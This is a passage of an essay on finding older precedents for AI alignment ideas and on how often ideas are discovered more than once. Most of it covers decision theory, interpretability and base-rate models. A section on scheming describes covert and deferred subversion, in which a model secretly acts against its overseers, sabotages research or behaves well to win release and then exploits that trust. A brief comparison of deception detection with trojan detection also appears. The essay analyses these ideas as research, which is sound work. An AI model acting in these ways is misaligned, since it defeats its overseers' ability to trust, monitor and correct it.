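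Specialists are also useful in less formal searches. In Greenhalgh and Peacock's audit, nearly a quarter of the sources came from the team's own knowledge and contacts. A database search would probably have found some of those sources anyway, so the figure does not show how many the review would have missed without personal knowledge and contacts.

The best people to ask are those who have had to read widely in their field, such as survey and handbook writers, journal editors, and historians of the discipline. Older and retired scholars may remember work that predates the databases. The expert's subfield also matters. Feng and colleagues write that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions their agent solved, but an economist who studies auctions may know little about severance pay. The translation table shows which subfields to approach, and each person can suggest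 others to ask.

### Describing the idea without its name

A specialist who hears "mesa-optimizer" can only say that the term is unfamiliar. Kulikowski's instruction to the language model also works for people, with small changes. The description given to a specialist should state who is involved, what each party wants and can observe, and what goes wrong, without naming the field or using any coined term. Kulikowski's example replaces "PageRank", Google's method of ranking web pages, with a description of a random walk on a network.

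A first description of a mesa-optimizer might read: "Someone chooses a decision-maker by its results. The decision-maker has its own aim, which led to good results while it was being chosen. Later, circumstances change, and it pursues that aim at the chooser's expense." A labour economist might think of hiring, a political scientist of candidates for office, and a biologist of tastes that evolution favoured when sugar was scarce. The searcher would still have to grade each against the element chart. Adding one concrete case from the specialist's own field helps, since people often recognise an example sooner than an abstraction.

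How the searcher words the question matters as much as how they describe the idea. "What do people in your field call this, and who has written about it?" is better than "Is this new?", because a polite person who can't think of any earlier work will say yes to the latter. If the answer is "nothing", the searcher can ask for the nearest work and what it lacks. The searcher should wait until after that to show the specialist the candidates found by software and ask for a grade, because seeing them first could narrow what the specialist thinks of.

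### Why one "never heard of it" is weak evidence

Specialists know only a small part of their own literature. As a graduate student, Sawhney worked on Erdős problem 490 and presented it to other students as a beautiful open question. He later found that somebody had solved it in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Even the author of a precedent may not recognise it. Feng and colleagues found the answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to know they had answered one of Erdős's questions.

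Asking several specialists can make it much less likely that a precedent is missed. Suppose a precedent exists and each specialist in the right field has a 30% chance of knowing it and recognising it from the description. One specialist will miss it 70% of the time, three will all miss it 34% of the time, and six will all miss it 12% of the time. The 30% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the specialists' gaps in knowledge are independent. Six people who trained in the same department will tend to have read the same things, so asking all of them may be little better than asking one.

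A reasonable minimum for a claim that others will rely on would be to ask three specialists, from different subfields and generations, in each of the four or five fields most likely to contain a precedent. No study supports that exact number, and asking someone in every likely field matters more than asking three in each.

The search log should record each specialist's field, the date, the exact description they received and their answer. It should also list the specialists who did not reply, because a missing reply does not mean that the specialist knew of no precedent.

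## Alignment ideas that were later matched to older work

Two LessWrong discussions contain several detailed attempts to match alignment ideas to older work. Muehlhauser started the first in 2012 with his list of academic counterparts to Yudkowsky's essays. Stephen Casper, who studies how to interpret neural networks, started the second in 2023, when he wrote that people in AI safety had reinvented or renamed ideas from the rest of computer science. In both, people who knew the newer work well replied, which makes it easier to judge how close each match is.

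### Timeless decision theory and Spohn's decision nodes

In Newcomb's problem, a person may take one or both of two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The opaque box holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected them to take both. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Most of its supporters take both boxes, because their choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box and taking both always yields $1,000 more. Yet people who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000, while those who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million.

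Yudkowsky presented timeless decision theory in 2009 and 2010 as a theory that takes one box. Muehlhauser said that he and another forum member had each come across the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in the summer of 2012. In *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, he wrote that Spohn had already discovered Yudkowsky's algorithm, and he listed three steps that the two theories share:

1. Both draw the problem as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and add a node for the process by which the agent decides.
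2. Both treat a choice as an intervention at that node, so that whatever lies upstream of it no longer matters.
3. Both choose the value of the node that has the highest expected payoff.

One of the three Spohn papers that Muehlhauser cited, *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, appeared in 2012, after Yudkowsky's work. However, Spohn notes in the paper that he presented a first version at a conference in April 2003.

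Spohn had defended taking both boxes since the 1970s, but he changed his mind by separating the decision from the action. An ordinary graph of the problem has no arrow between the action and the prediction. Spohn adds a node for the agent's state of mind, including the intention to take one box or two. If the agent already had that intention when the predictor made the prediction, the intention is a common cause of the prediction and the action, so the action doesn't need to affect the past. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for deciding on one box and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for deciding on both.

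Spohn credits the idea of putting the decision into the graph to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who published it in 1982. Eells still argued for taking both boxes, because in his graph an unknown earlier factor, not the decision, caused the prediction. So the first of Muehlhauser's three steps is at least two decades older than Spohn's version.

Yudkowsky's node instead represents a mathematical fact. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, explains it with two calculators, one built by Mayan engineers and the other by Chinese cartographers. The two groups have never been in contact, but both use their machines to multiply the same two numbers. Someone who doesn't know the product, but sees that the third digit on the Chinese machine is odd, should conclude that the third digit on the Mayan machine is odd too. An ordinary causal graph doesn't support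 this conclusion. Once the observer knows that both machines multiply correctly, no physical cause is left to connect their outputs, so the graph treats them as independent. Timeless decision theory adds a node for the product, with an arrow to each machine. An agent that uses the theory regards its own decision as the output of a computation, which will be the same wherever that computation runs.

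A commenter on Muehlhauser's post wrote that Spohn was missing the idea of decisions as algorithms whose separate runs give correlated outputs, and so "couldn't give a good argument" for cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Spohn's own papers support the first part. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) relies on the principle that a prediction and a decision can correlate only if one causes the other or they share a cause. The two calculators are a counterexample. The principle also forces Spohn to date the decision before the prediction, even for someone who first hears of the problem while standing in front of the boxes. He suggests that such a person may discover they were committed to one box all along, but concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Timeless decision theory avoids the difficulty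 because the result of a computation has no date.

The second part needs qualifying, because Spohn did argue for cooperation. Two causal decision theorists would betray each other, because each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Spohn draws a two-way arrow between the players' decision nodes and concludes that fully rational players would cooperate, even without communicating. He does not clearly explain what connects them. When an imagined opponent asks about this in a dialogue he wrote to test his position, the reply compares the players to entangled photons. Timeless decision theory does specify the connection, which is that the two players run the same computation, but it then needs a criterion for how similar two computations must be to count as the same.

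Yudkowsky objected to the second shared step, saying that his theory does not cut the node off from its causes. An agent that can observe its own algorithm, but not yet the output, already has all the information those causes could provide. Muehlhauser edited his description to allow for this. The difference seems minor, since Altair, then a research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, also describes the theory as severing the connections above the node.

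Yudkowsky acknowledged an informal forerunner in "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea from the 1980s that people who reason alike should expect to choose alike. Hofstadter's link between similar reasoners and Spohn's graph with a decision node are each a partial match, since neither man had both ideas.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) cites Spohn's 2012 paper, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues later named Spohn among several people who had explored similar ideas. The match still didn't become widely known. About eleven years after Muehlhauser's post, a LessWrong member who had just read Spohn was "astounded" that they had never heard of him.

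### Polysemanticity, superposition and entanglement

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and called them "polysemantic". One explanation is "superposition", in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

Casper listed older work on both ideas. In 1989, Thorpe studied "distributed coding", in which a representation holds more concepts than it has dimensions. Bengio and colleagues described the "entanglement" of features across neurons in 2012, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. In 2016, Arora and colleagues wrote that the meanings of "polysemous" words are in "superposition" in the list of numbers that represents each word. Casper concluded that much of the safety researchers' work on these topics was "not very novel".

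A small example shows why the candidates deserve different grades. Suppose a network has two neurons to represent an object's size and brightness. If one neuron carries size plus brightness and the other carries size minus brightness, each neuron responds to both features, so the features are entangled. Both can still be recovered, because adding the neurons' values gives twice the size and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the brightness. With three features and two neurons, no such calculation can always recover all three. The network can represent them adequately only if the features seldom occur together.

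The literature on entanglement covers neurons that mix features, so it is probably a full match for polysemanticity. Superposition is defined by having more features than neurons. Entanglement doesn't require this, but Thorpe's distributed coding includes it. Arora and colleagues come closest to superposition. They showed that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors of its meanings, and they recovered the meanings by assuming that only a few contribute to any one word. But their work is a partial match, because they studied word vectors rather than the neurons inside a network.

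One commenter doubted that Casper could produce an older paper on entanglement that made the same points as the newer articles and ran very similar experiments. The commenter thought a convincing charge of reinvention would name a result claimed as new and the earlier paper containing it. Casper named no such paper in his reply. He said his complaint went beyond missing citations, because the articles had started a separate line of research that caused confusion and redundant work.

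The commenter was asking for a full match for the whole body of work, which Casper's examples do not provide, but they do refute the broader claim that nobody had studied the problem. Casper also believed that Olah and colleagues knew about the entanglement research when they wrote their 2020 article, which mentioned it once without a citation. A 2022 article by an overlapping group discussed earlier work much more thoroughly.

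*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how two groups came to work on the same questions. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. The approach was new in computer vision, but in 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models, where other researchers had spent about five years studying neurons, attention patterns and internal representations. In that field, the same goals and methods continued existing work. A claim that an idea is new can therefore be true in the field where the idea started but false in a field where it is later applied.

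Saphra and Wiegreffe also found a clear misattribution of activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal values from one run of a network into another to see how the output changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Many tutorials list only papers from 2021 or 2022 onward, so newcomers who rely on them may never see the earlier work.

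Even so, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer group with advances. Previous researchers had described individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw information from earlier words. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern.

### Shorter cases from the same discussion

Casper made a narrower complaint about contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal values, to separate true statements from false ones without labels marking which were which. They gave it pairs of contradictory statements and trained it to assign each pair probabilities that add up to one. Casper thought "contrastive probing" would have been a better name. He pointed out that the paper did not discuss earlier research on probes and that Hoyt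 and colleagues had already trained probes without labels in 2021. He called these objections nitpicks. The match is partial because his examples of earlier work cover probes and training without labels, but not the rule about probabilities.

A commenter noticed that causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, resembled work on causal abstraction that Geiger, Icard and Potts had been publishing with colleagues since 2020. In causal scrubbing, researchers test a hypothesis about how a network works by replacing some of the network's internal values with values from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. They then check whether the network still performs as well. Researchers using causal abstraction also swap internal values between inputs, to check whether a simpler causal model correctly describes the network.

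Someone from the causal scrubbing team replied that they had known the older work well and considered it "importantly different", but had forgotten to cite it. They hoped to cite it in a forthcoming paper. A missing citation therefore does not prove that a team was unaware of older work. The team member did not explain how the two methods differ. Both share a purpose and a basic technique, so a partial match is the safest grade until someone compares them in detail.

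The standard approach to causality, which Judea Pearl developed, starts with a given set of variables. Scott Garrabrant devised finite factored sets partly to ask what can be inferred without choosing the variables first. A commenter complained that alignment researchers ignored recent academic work on causality and linked to a survey of it. Another reader took this to mean that academics already had Garrabrant's framework, but could not find it in the survey. The first commenter then explained that Garrabrant's framework and the academic work were distinct and shared only the question of how to study causes when nobody has defined the variables.

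The commenter still thought that Garrabrant's followers were unlikely to find anything new without knowing what hundreds of other researchers had tried. That is a good reason to read the literature, but not evidence that it contains the framework.

Readers also thought Casper had pushed some comparisons too far. He described detecting deception in AI systems as almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a network, usually by tampering with its training data. One reader answered that trojan detectors exploit a sharp change in behaviour when a certain cue appears. A deceptive system may show no such change, and whether it counts as deceptive depends on how it reasons. If those differences are essential to the idea, earlier work on trojans is at most a partial match.

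### Covert and deferred subversion

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, make a stronger claim than most of Casper's. They say that two terms from research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, are unnecessary because economists already have the concepts. In "covert subversion", a term they take from Meinke and colleagues (2024), the system acts against its overseers now and hides it. In "deferred subversion", it first wins trust or autonomy and exploits them later.

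They equate covert subversion with hidden action (moral hazard), as when an employer cannot see how hard an employee works. They equate deferred subversion with hidden information (adverse selection), as when a used-car seller knows about defects that the buyer cannot see.

| Element | Textbook example | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Covert: the agent's goal conflicts with the principal's | The employee would rather not work hard | Yes |
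| Covert: the agent acts on its goal, and the principal cannot see this | The employer cannot observe effort | Yes |
| Covert: the agent works to stay hidden | Effort is hard to observe whatever the employee does | No |
| Deferred: the agent conceals what kind of agent it is | The seller conceals the car's defects | Yes |
| Deferred: it gains trust or autonomy by doing so | The seller gains a higher price | Partly |
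| Deferred: it later uses these against the principal | The seller takes the money and leaves | No |

Both are therefore partial matches. On active concealment, Rauba and colleagues mention that employees find ways around monitoring systems, but the work they cite for this is from 2025, too late to be a precedent for a term from 2024.

Deferred subversion also combines the two economic concepts, because the agent first hides its type and then takes a harmful action. Research on reputation in economics has a closer counterpart, Joel Sobel's 1985 model of someone who takes advice from a person who may be a friend or an enemy. The enemy gives honest advice for a while to build trust, then misleads the listener when enough is at stake. This model seems to contain all three elements, so it is probably a full match. Rauba and colleagues may have been right that economists had the idea, even though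 the concept they chose does not quite fit.

Rauba and colleagues also acknowledge that economists distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard by whether the information gap matters before or after the parties sign a contract, and an AI system doesn't sign one. They suggest treating public release as the contract. But then a model that sabotages research inside the company before its release is taking a hidden action, which is moral hazard, before any contract exists. Treating the first internal use as the contract would avoid this, but then a model that behaves well in internal use to secure its public release is concealing its type, which is adverse selection, after the contract. The boundary between the two concepts therefore depends on which of the overseers' decisions is treated as the contract.

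The economists' remedies may carry over less well than their concepts. In an example from the paper, the owner of a gold mine cannot see whether a worker is working hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the find is worth $500. With a fixed wage, the worker shirks and the owner expects a profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus for a $2,000 find makes hard work worthwhile for the worker and raises the expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus works because the worker wants money and the owner can see the gold. The overseers of a scheming model may not know its goals, and the model may be able to falsify the results they see.

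### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

One claim of novelty from the 2012 discussion may still hold. It concerns programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. J. V. Howard described such programs in 1988, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for stable outcomes between them. One simple program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise betrays. Two copies cooperate, and nobody can exploit them, but a single extra space in one copy makes them betray each other.

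Members of LessWrong found a way around this with Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Suppose that each of two programs cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and otherwise betrays. The argument then runs as follows:

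1. Let *S* be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If a proof of *S* exists, each program can use it to prove that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so *S* is true.
3. The formal system can verify step 2, so it can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *S*. Given enough time, both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Unlike in the earlier example, the two programs can have completely different texts, as long as each follows the rule.

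The commenter who called these results new in 2012 also said that one forum member's first approach had been very similar to program equilibrium, so the forum seems to have rediscovered the older idea before going beyond it. LaVictoire, Barasz, Christiano and others acknowledged the connection in the subtitle of a May 2013 draft, "Program Equilibrium via Provability Logic", which is listed in a comment on Scott Aaronson's blog post *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago*.

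Program equilibrium is a partial match, because its programs read each other and cooperate but do not use proofs. By the early 2010s, the computer scientist Wiebe van der Hoek and colleagues were also trying to replace the comparison of texts with reasoning about what the other program does. They used model checking, an automated way of verifying a program's behaviour, rather than Löb's theorem. Neither example contradicts the narrow claim that nobody had previously used the theorem to make differently written programs cooperate. But the commenter described no search, and specialists in provability logic, who are the most likely to know of a counterexample, may never have heard the claim.

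### A case from medicine

Reinvention also happens in fields with peer review and long-established journals. In 1994, Mary Tai published a method in *Diabetes Care* that she called "Tai's model". It finds the area under a curve, such as a graph of a patient's blood sugar over several hours, by dividing it into strips, each a rectangle with a triangle on top, and adding up their areas.

Later that year, several readers wrote to the journal to say that the method was the trapezoidal rule, which appears in introductory calculus textbooks. Tai replied that she had worked it out independently in 1981, that colleagues had asked her to publish it so they could cite it, and that it used rectangles and triangles, not trapezoids.

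A single strip is enough to test her last point. If blood sugar rises from 5 to 9 units over 30 minutes, the rectangle has an area of 30 × 5 = 150 and the triangle ½ × 30 × 4 = 60, for a total of 210. The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width by the average height, which also gives 30 × (5 + 9)/2 = 210. The two methods are a full match because a rectangle with a right-angled triangle on top is a trapezoid, so they agree for any strip.

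Tai's readers could identify the older work within months because her idea was an exact formula that many of them had learned as students. Few alignment ideas are so easy to check. The episode also shows that an idea can be discovered independently without being new.

### When reinvention is still useful

Some people who answered Casper defended reinvention. One thought it normal for two groups to study the same thing under different names, because each group has its own perspective and separate names can help people keep different interpretations apart. Another argued that nobody draws every conclusion from what they have read, so restating an old idea can lead people to consequences they had missed. People who work something out for themselves also learn a method, which they would not get from reading the answer.

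Casper agreed that restating an idea can be productive but did not think it had been productive in these cases. He said that research on disentanglement had produced useful methods that the safety researchers lacked, and that the different terms had confused and limited him in his own work.

Timeless decision theory is a plausible case of someone benefiting from not having read the literature, which supports those who defend the practice. Yudkowsky started from computer programs, while Spohn started from a philosophical account of how intentions cause actions. Nobody can know what would have happened if Yudkowsky had begun with Spohn's graphs, but he might have accepted the assumption that every correlation has a causal explanation and so missed the link between separate runs of one computation, which Spohn lacked.

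Saphra and Wiegreffe document a good deal of repeated work in interpretability research, but they also credit the newcomers with the field's popularity and much of its energy. It is hard to say whether their contribution outweighs the duplication, because the newcomers might have brought the same energy if they had read the earlier papers first.

These benefits don't depend on believing that the idea is new. Someone can work on a problem alone for a few months and then search the literature before publishing, which preserves the fresh perspective and still gives readers the older results. Comparing the new work with the old also shows what the reinvention added. For example, nobody could say which parts of timeless decision theory were original until somebody had read both Spohn and Yudkowsky.

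### The cases compared

| Newer idea | Older work | Who made the comparison | What the older work lacks | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless decision theory (2009–2010) | Spohn, from 2003 | Muehlhauser and another forum member, 2012 | Decisions as computations that other agents may share | Partial match |
| Polysemantic neurons (2020) | Entanglement, from 2012 | Casper, 2023 | Probably nothing essential | Full match, probably |
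| Superposition in networks (2020) | Thorpe, 1989; Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Casper, 2023 | The application to neurons inside a network | Partial match |
| Contrast-consistent search (2022) | Probes trained without labels, 2021 | Casper, 2023 | The rule that paired probabilities add up to one | Partial match |
| Causal scrubbing (2022) | Causal abstraction, from 2020 | A commenter, 2023 | Unclear, though the team says the two differ | Partial match |
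| Finite factored sets | Academic research on finding causal variables | A commenter, 2023 | Garrabrant's framework | Same question only |
| Covert subversion (2024) | Hidden action | Rauba and colleagues | Active concealment | Partial match |
| Deferred subversion | Hidden information | Rauba and colleagues | The later use of trust against the principal | Partial match, but Sobel's 1985 model is probably a full one |
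| Cooperation by Löb's theorem | Program equilibrium, from 1988 | A commenter, 2012 | Proofs about the other program | Partial match |
| Tai's model (1994) | The trapezoidal rule | Readers of the journal, 1994 | Nothing | Full match |

These cases can't show what share of alignment ideas have precedents, because the table includes only ideas for which somebody noticed a resemblance and wrote it down. It leaves out ideas that have no precedent and ideas whose precedent nobody has found. It probably also over-represents matches that are easy to notice. Most of the older work comes from decision theory, machine learning or basic economics, which many alignment researchers know something about. If an idea's closest precedent is in church law or military history, it would be found only if somebody who knows both subjects came across it.

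## How often ideas are discovered more than once

Multiple discovery is when two or more people reach the same idea independently. The more often this happens, the more likely a no-precedent claim is to be false before anyone has searched. Suppose two researchers search equally hard and find nothing. One has an idea that thousands of economists had reason to think of, and the other has an idea about a kind of neural network invented three years ago. The first researcher should be less confident that the idea is new, because a precedent was more likely to begin with.

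Evidence for the base rate, the starting probability that an idea has been discovered more than once, has to come from other fields because the known alignment cases can't supply it. Sociologists' long lists of multiple discoveries make them look normal, while counts of modern papers and patents make them look rare. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what is counted.

### Lists of multiple discoveries

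In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list, compiled from histories of science and technology, of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Some discoverers worked decades apart. Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists found them again in 1900. Ogburn thought some inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. For example, once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat.

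The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that people had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of multiple discovery itself. Historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all remarked on it over the previous century and a half, and Francis Bacon had written down the main parts of the theory about 350 years earlier. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries in detail.

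Merton went further than Ogburn and argued that multiple discovery is the normal case. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, if a discovery has only one discoverer, somebody else would usually have made it too. The others stop when they hear that the first scientist has published, so the record shows a single name. One of Merton's arguments for this is that scientists worry so much about priority because they expect rivals to reach the same result, which the historian John Hedley Brooke considers among the more plausible.

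Scientists do worry about being scooped, but they may overestimate how close their rivals are. Merton's claim is also about what would have happened later, whereas a no-precedent claim is about what somebody has already written. Even if Wallace would have supplied the theory without Darwin, nobody need have had it before the two of them. Merton could therefore be right about science in general even if most new ideas had no precedent.

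The lists can't show how often ideas are discovered more than once, because their compilers did not count discoveries made by only one person. They also relied on someone noticing each duplicate, often because the discoverers quarrelled. Merton and Barber found disputes over priority in 92% of their 36 cases from before 1700, but in only 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. An economist who published an idea in 1985 is unlikely to claim priority over a post on an alignment forum he has never read, so the duplicate could easily go unrecorded.

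### Counts that include single discoveries

To estimate how often ideas are discovered more than once, researchers need a collection of ideas not chosen for being duplicates. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*

The earliest study is Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of those who answered, 63% said that another researcher had published their result first at least once in their career, and 1.2% said that this had already happened with their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the chance over a whole project would be about 2.5%.

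Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from a shared database of the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Scientists normally deposit each finished structure there, and it stays confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had independently finished work on the same protein, even if one team published first. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

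Painter and colleagues studied the words that researchers brought into evolutionary medicine, usually by borrowing a concept from another field. Of 3,488 new terms that stayed in use, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery was closer to 2 or 3%, because the same author sometimes wrote both papers. Similarly, when an alignment researcher introduces an idea from economics, another may have just done the same.

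Michaël Bikard looked for "idea twins", which are pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together in the same parenthesis. He found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, a medical database, or about four pairs per 10,000 papers. This is certainly an undercount, because his method includes a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three later papers with full text available cite both. It would miss neglected work such as Vosgerau's article on migraine and magnesium. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Bikard adds that some twins are more alike than others, and that his method works because scientists are willing to share credit.

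The figures for patents are lower still. Until 2013, the US patent office gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, and when two applicants claimed the same invention, it held a proceeding to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds found 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

These studies measure how often two people have an idea at about the same time. A precedent can be much older, so its probability depends on how small yearly chances add up. Clancy does this calculation for future rediscovery. If the chance that somebody publishes an idea is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does in 20 years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%.

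Patents also provide some direct evidence of later rediscovery. Among 1.4 million US patents, examiners cited about 14% as a reason to reject a later application for lack of novelty over roughly the next ten years. Many of those rejections concerned only part of an application, and Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patents were truly reinvented. He puts little weight on the figure because some applicants may have copied the older patent, and others who would have reinvented it probably found it in a search and gave up.

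### Simonton's Poisson model

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance could explain the pattern in the historical lists. His model assumes that many people could discover each idea, that each of them has a small chance of doing so, and that they succeed or fail independently. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If an idea has *m* discoverers on average, the chance that it has exactly *k* is

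*m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already illustrated the model in 1963 with 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples, so *m* is 1. About 368 apples have no hand on them, another 368 have exactly one, and the rest have two or more.

The lists include only ideas with at least two discoverers, but these are enough to estimate *m*. In the model, the number of ideas with three discoverers divided by the number with two should equal *m*/3. Merton and Barber's sample had 51 ideas with three discoverers and 179 with two, which gives an *m* of 0.85. Comparing ideas with four discoverers to those with three gives 1.33. The next table compares the whole sample with the model's predictions for *m* = 1.

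| Independent discoverers | Cases in Merton and Barber's sample | Poisson model with *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The model fits the small groups well. It predicts far too few ideas with six or more discoverers, probably because some ideas attract many more people than others.

Simonton's model also implies how many discoveries should be multiple. An idea has at least one discoverer with probability 1 − e^(−*m*), and exactly one with probability *m* × e^(−*m*). The share of discovered ideas that have two or more discoverers is therefore

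1 − *m* × e^(−*m*) / (1 − e^(−*m*))

which is 0.42 at *m* = 1.

Someone who makes a no-precedent claim needs a slightly different number, the chance that a given discoverer was not the first. It follows from the same assumptions. Each idea has *m* discoverers on average, and every idea that anyone discovers has exactly one first discoverer, so the average number of first discoverers per idea is 1 − e^(−*m*). Dividing this by *m* gives the share of discoverers who were first. The chance that a discoverer was not first is

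1 − (1 − e^(−*m*)) / *m*

In Price's apple example, 1,000 men touch 632 different apples, so 632 men are the first to touch theirs and 368 (37%) are not. This rate is calculated from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it directly.

It also averages over everyone who ever has the idea, early or late. Someone who has it today comes after all the previous discoverers, so their risk of having been preceded is higher. If *m* is the average number of discoverers up to now, the chance that at least one person has already had the idea is 1 − e^(−*m*).

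| *m* | Discovered ideas with two or more discoverers | A given discoverer was not first | Someone who has the idea today was not first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Hill and Stein's 2.9% corresponds to an *m* of about 0.06, far below the value near 1 that fits the historical lists. Both figures may be right, because Hill and Stein counted nearly every protein structure in their field but only teams working at about the same time, while historians count famous discoveries over decades or centuries.

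### Objections to the counts

The historical estimate of *m* depends on the number of single discoveries, which nobody knows. The compilers left out nearly all of them, so the 42% comes from the shape of the Poisson curve. A different curve could fit the groups of two, three and four equally well and imply many more single discoveries. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* makes the same point about inventions, that many examples of multiple invention do not show how often it happens.

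Simonton's defenders can reply that the lists also leave out duplicates that nobody noticed. Merton describes findings that went unnoticed after publication until somebody made them again. Recent computer searches found published solutions to "open" Erdős problems, which suggests that such duplicates are not unusual, even in a field whose members read each other's work. The two omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

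Many of the listed discoveries also match only loosely. Ogburn and Thomas admitted that one discoverer's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's. They included the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace's 1796 version was more detailed than Kant's 1755 version. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's account differed too much from Harvey's. In both cases they had to decide how much of an idea someone needed to have described to count as its discoverer.

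In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin argued that scientists should get credit for a discovery only if it was part of their "central message", meaning what they emphasised and developed. His main example was the theory of employment that Keynes published in 1936. Other economists had claimed that Michał Kalecki in Poland and a group in Stockholm had reached it independently. Patinkin concluded that the theory was not the central message of either.

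Patinkin's test works for deciding who deserves credit, but it is too strict for judging a no-precedent claim. A passing comment solved Erdős problem 1043, and it refuted the belief that the problem was open even though it was not anyone's central message. His criticism of the lists still matters, because a partial match does not refute a claim about the whole idea. If only half the people on the lists had the complete idea, an *m* of 1 would fall to 0.5, and the chance that someone who has the idea today was not first would fall from 63% to 39%.

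The model also counts discoveries that were never published, which someone searching academic work could not find. For example, the physicist Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and later scientists made them again.

The assumption that discoverers are independent is also doubtful. Scientists who hear of a discovery stop looking for it, which makes duplicates rarer. In 1983, Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued that a model in which each discovery makes the next less likely fits the historical data better than Simonton's. But people with the same teachers and textbooks tend to notice the same things, which makes duplicates more common.

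Some apparent duplicates are borrowings that the borrower has forgotten, which Merton calls cryptomnesia. In a 1956 textbook, the statistician W. Allen Wallis and a co-author numbered each table by the page it was on. An economist then told Wallis that the same system appeared in a 1932 handbook. Wallis was almost certain he had the handbook in his office, and thought he might have seen the numbering there and forgotten it. Such a case should not count as independent discovery, but the earlier work is still a precedent.

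The most serious problem in applying the model is that *m* varies so much between ideas. Suppose that 90% of possible ideas have an *m* of 0.05 and 10% have an *m* of 2. The average is 0.245, and putting that into the second formula gives an 11% chance that a discoverer was not first. The true figure is 47%, because about four out of five discoverers are working on the popular ideas, those with an *m* of 2. Someone with a popular idea has a 57% chance of not being first, and someone with an unpopular one has about a 2% chance, so a useful base rate has to be for a particular kind of idea.

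### What changes the rate for alignment ideas

No study has measured *m* for alignment ideas, and evidence from other fields is a poor substitute. Ogburn and Thomas's list has no entries from economics, law or political theory, and almost all modern counts concern natural science or patents. This evidence still helps in judging what makes an alignment idea more or less likely to have a precedent.

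An idea is more likely to have been discovered before if people have had a reason to think of it for a long time. Lawyers have dealt for centuries with agents who misuse their authority, and economists have built formal models of incentives since at least the 1970s, so many people could have discovered a general idea about delegation, incentives or rational choice. Even an idea with only a 2% chance of being discovered each year has an expected number of discoveries, *m*, of 1 over 50 years.

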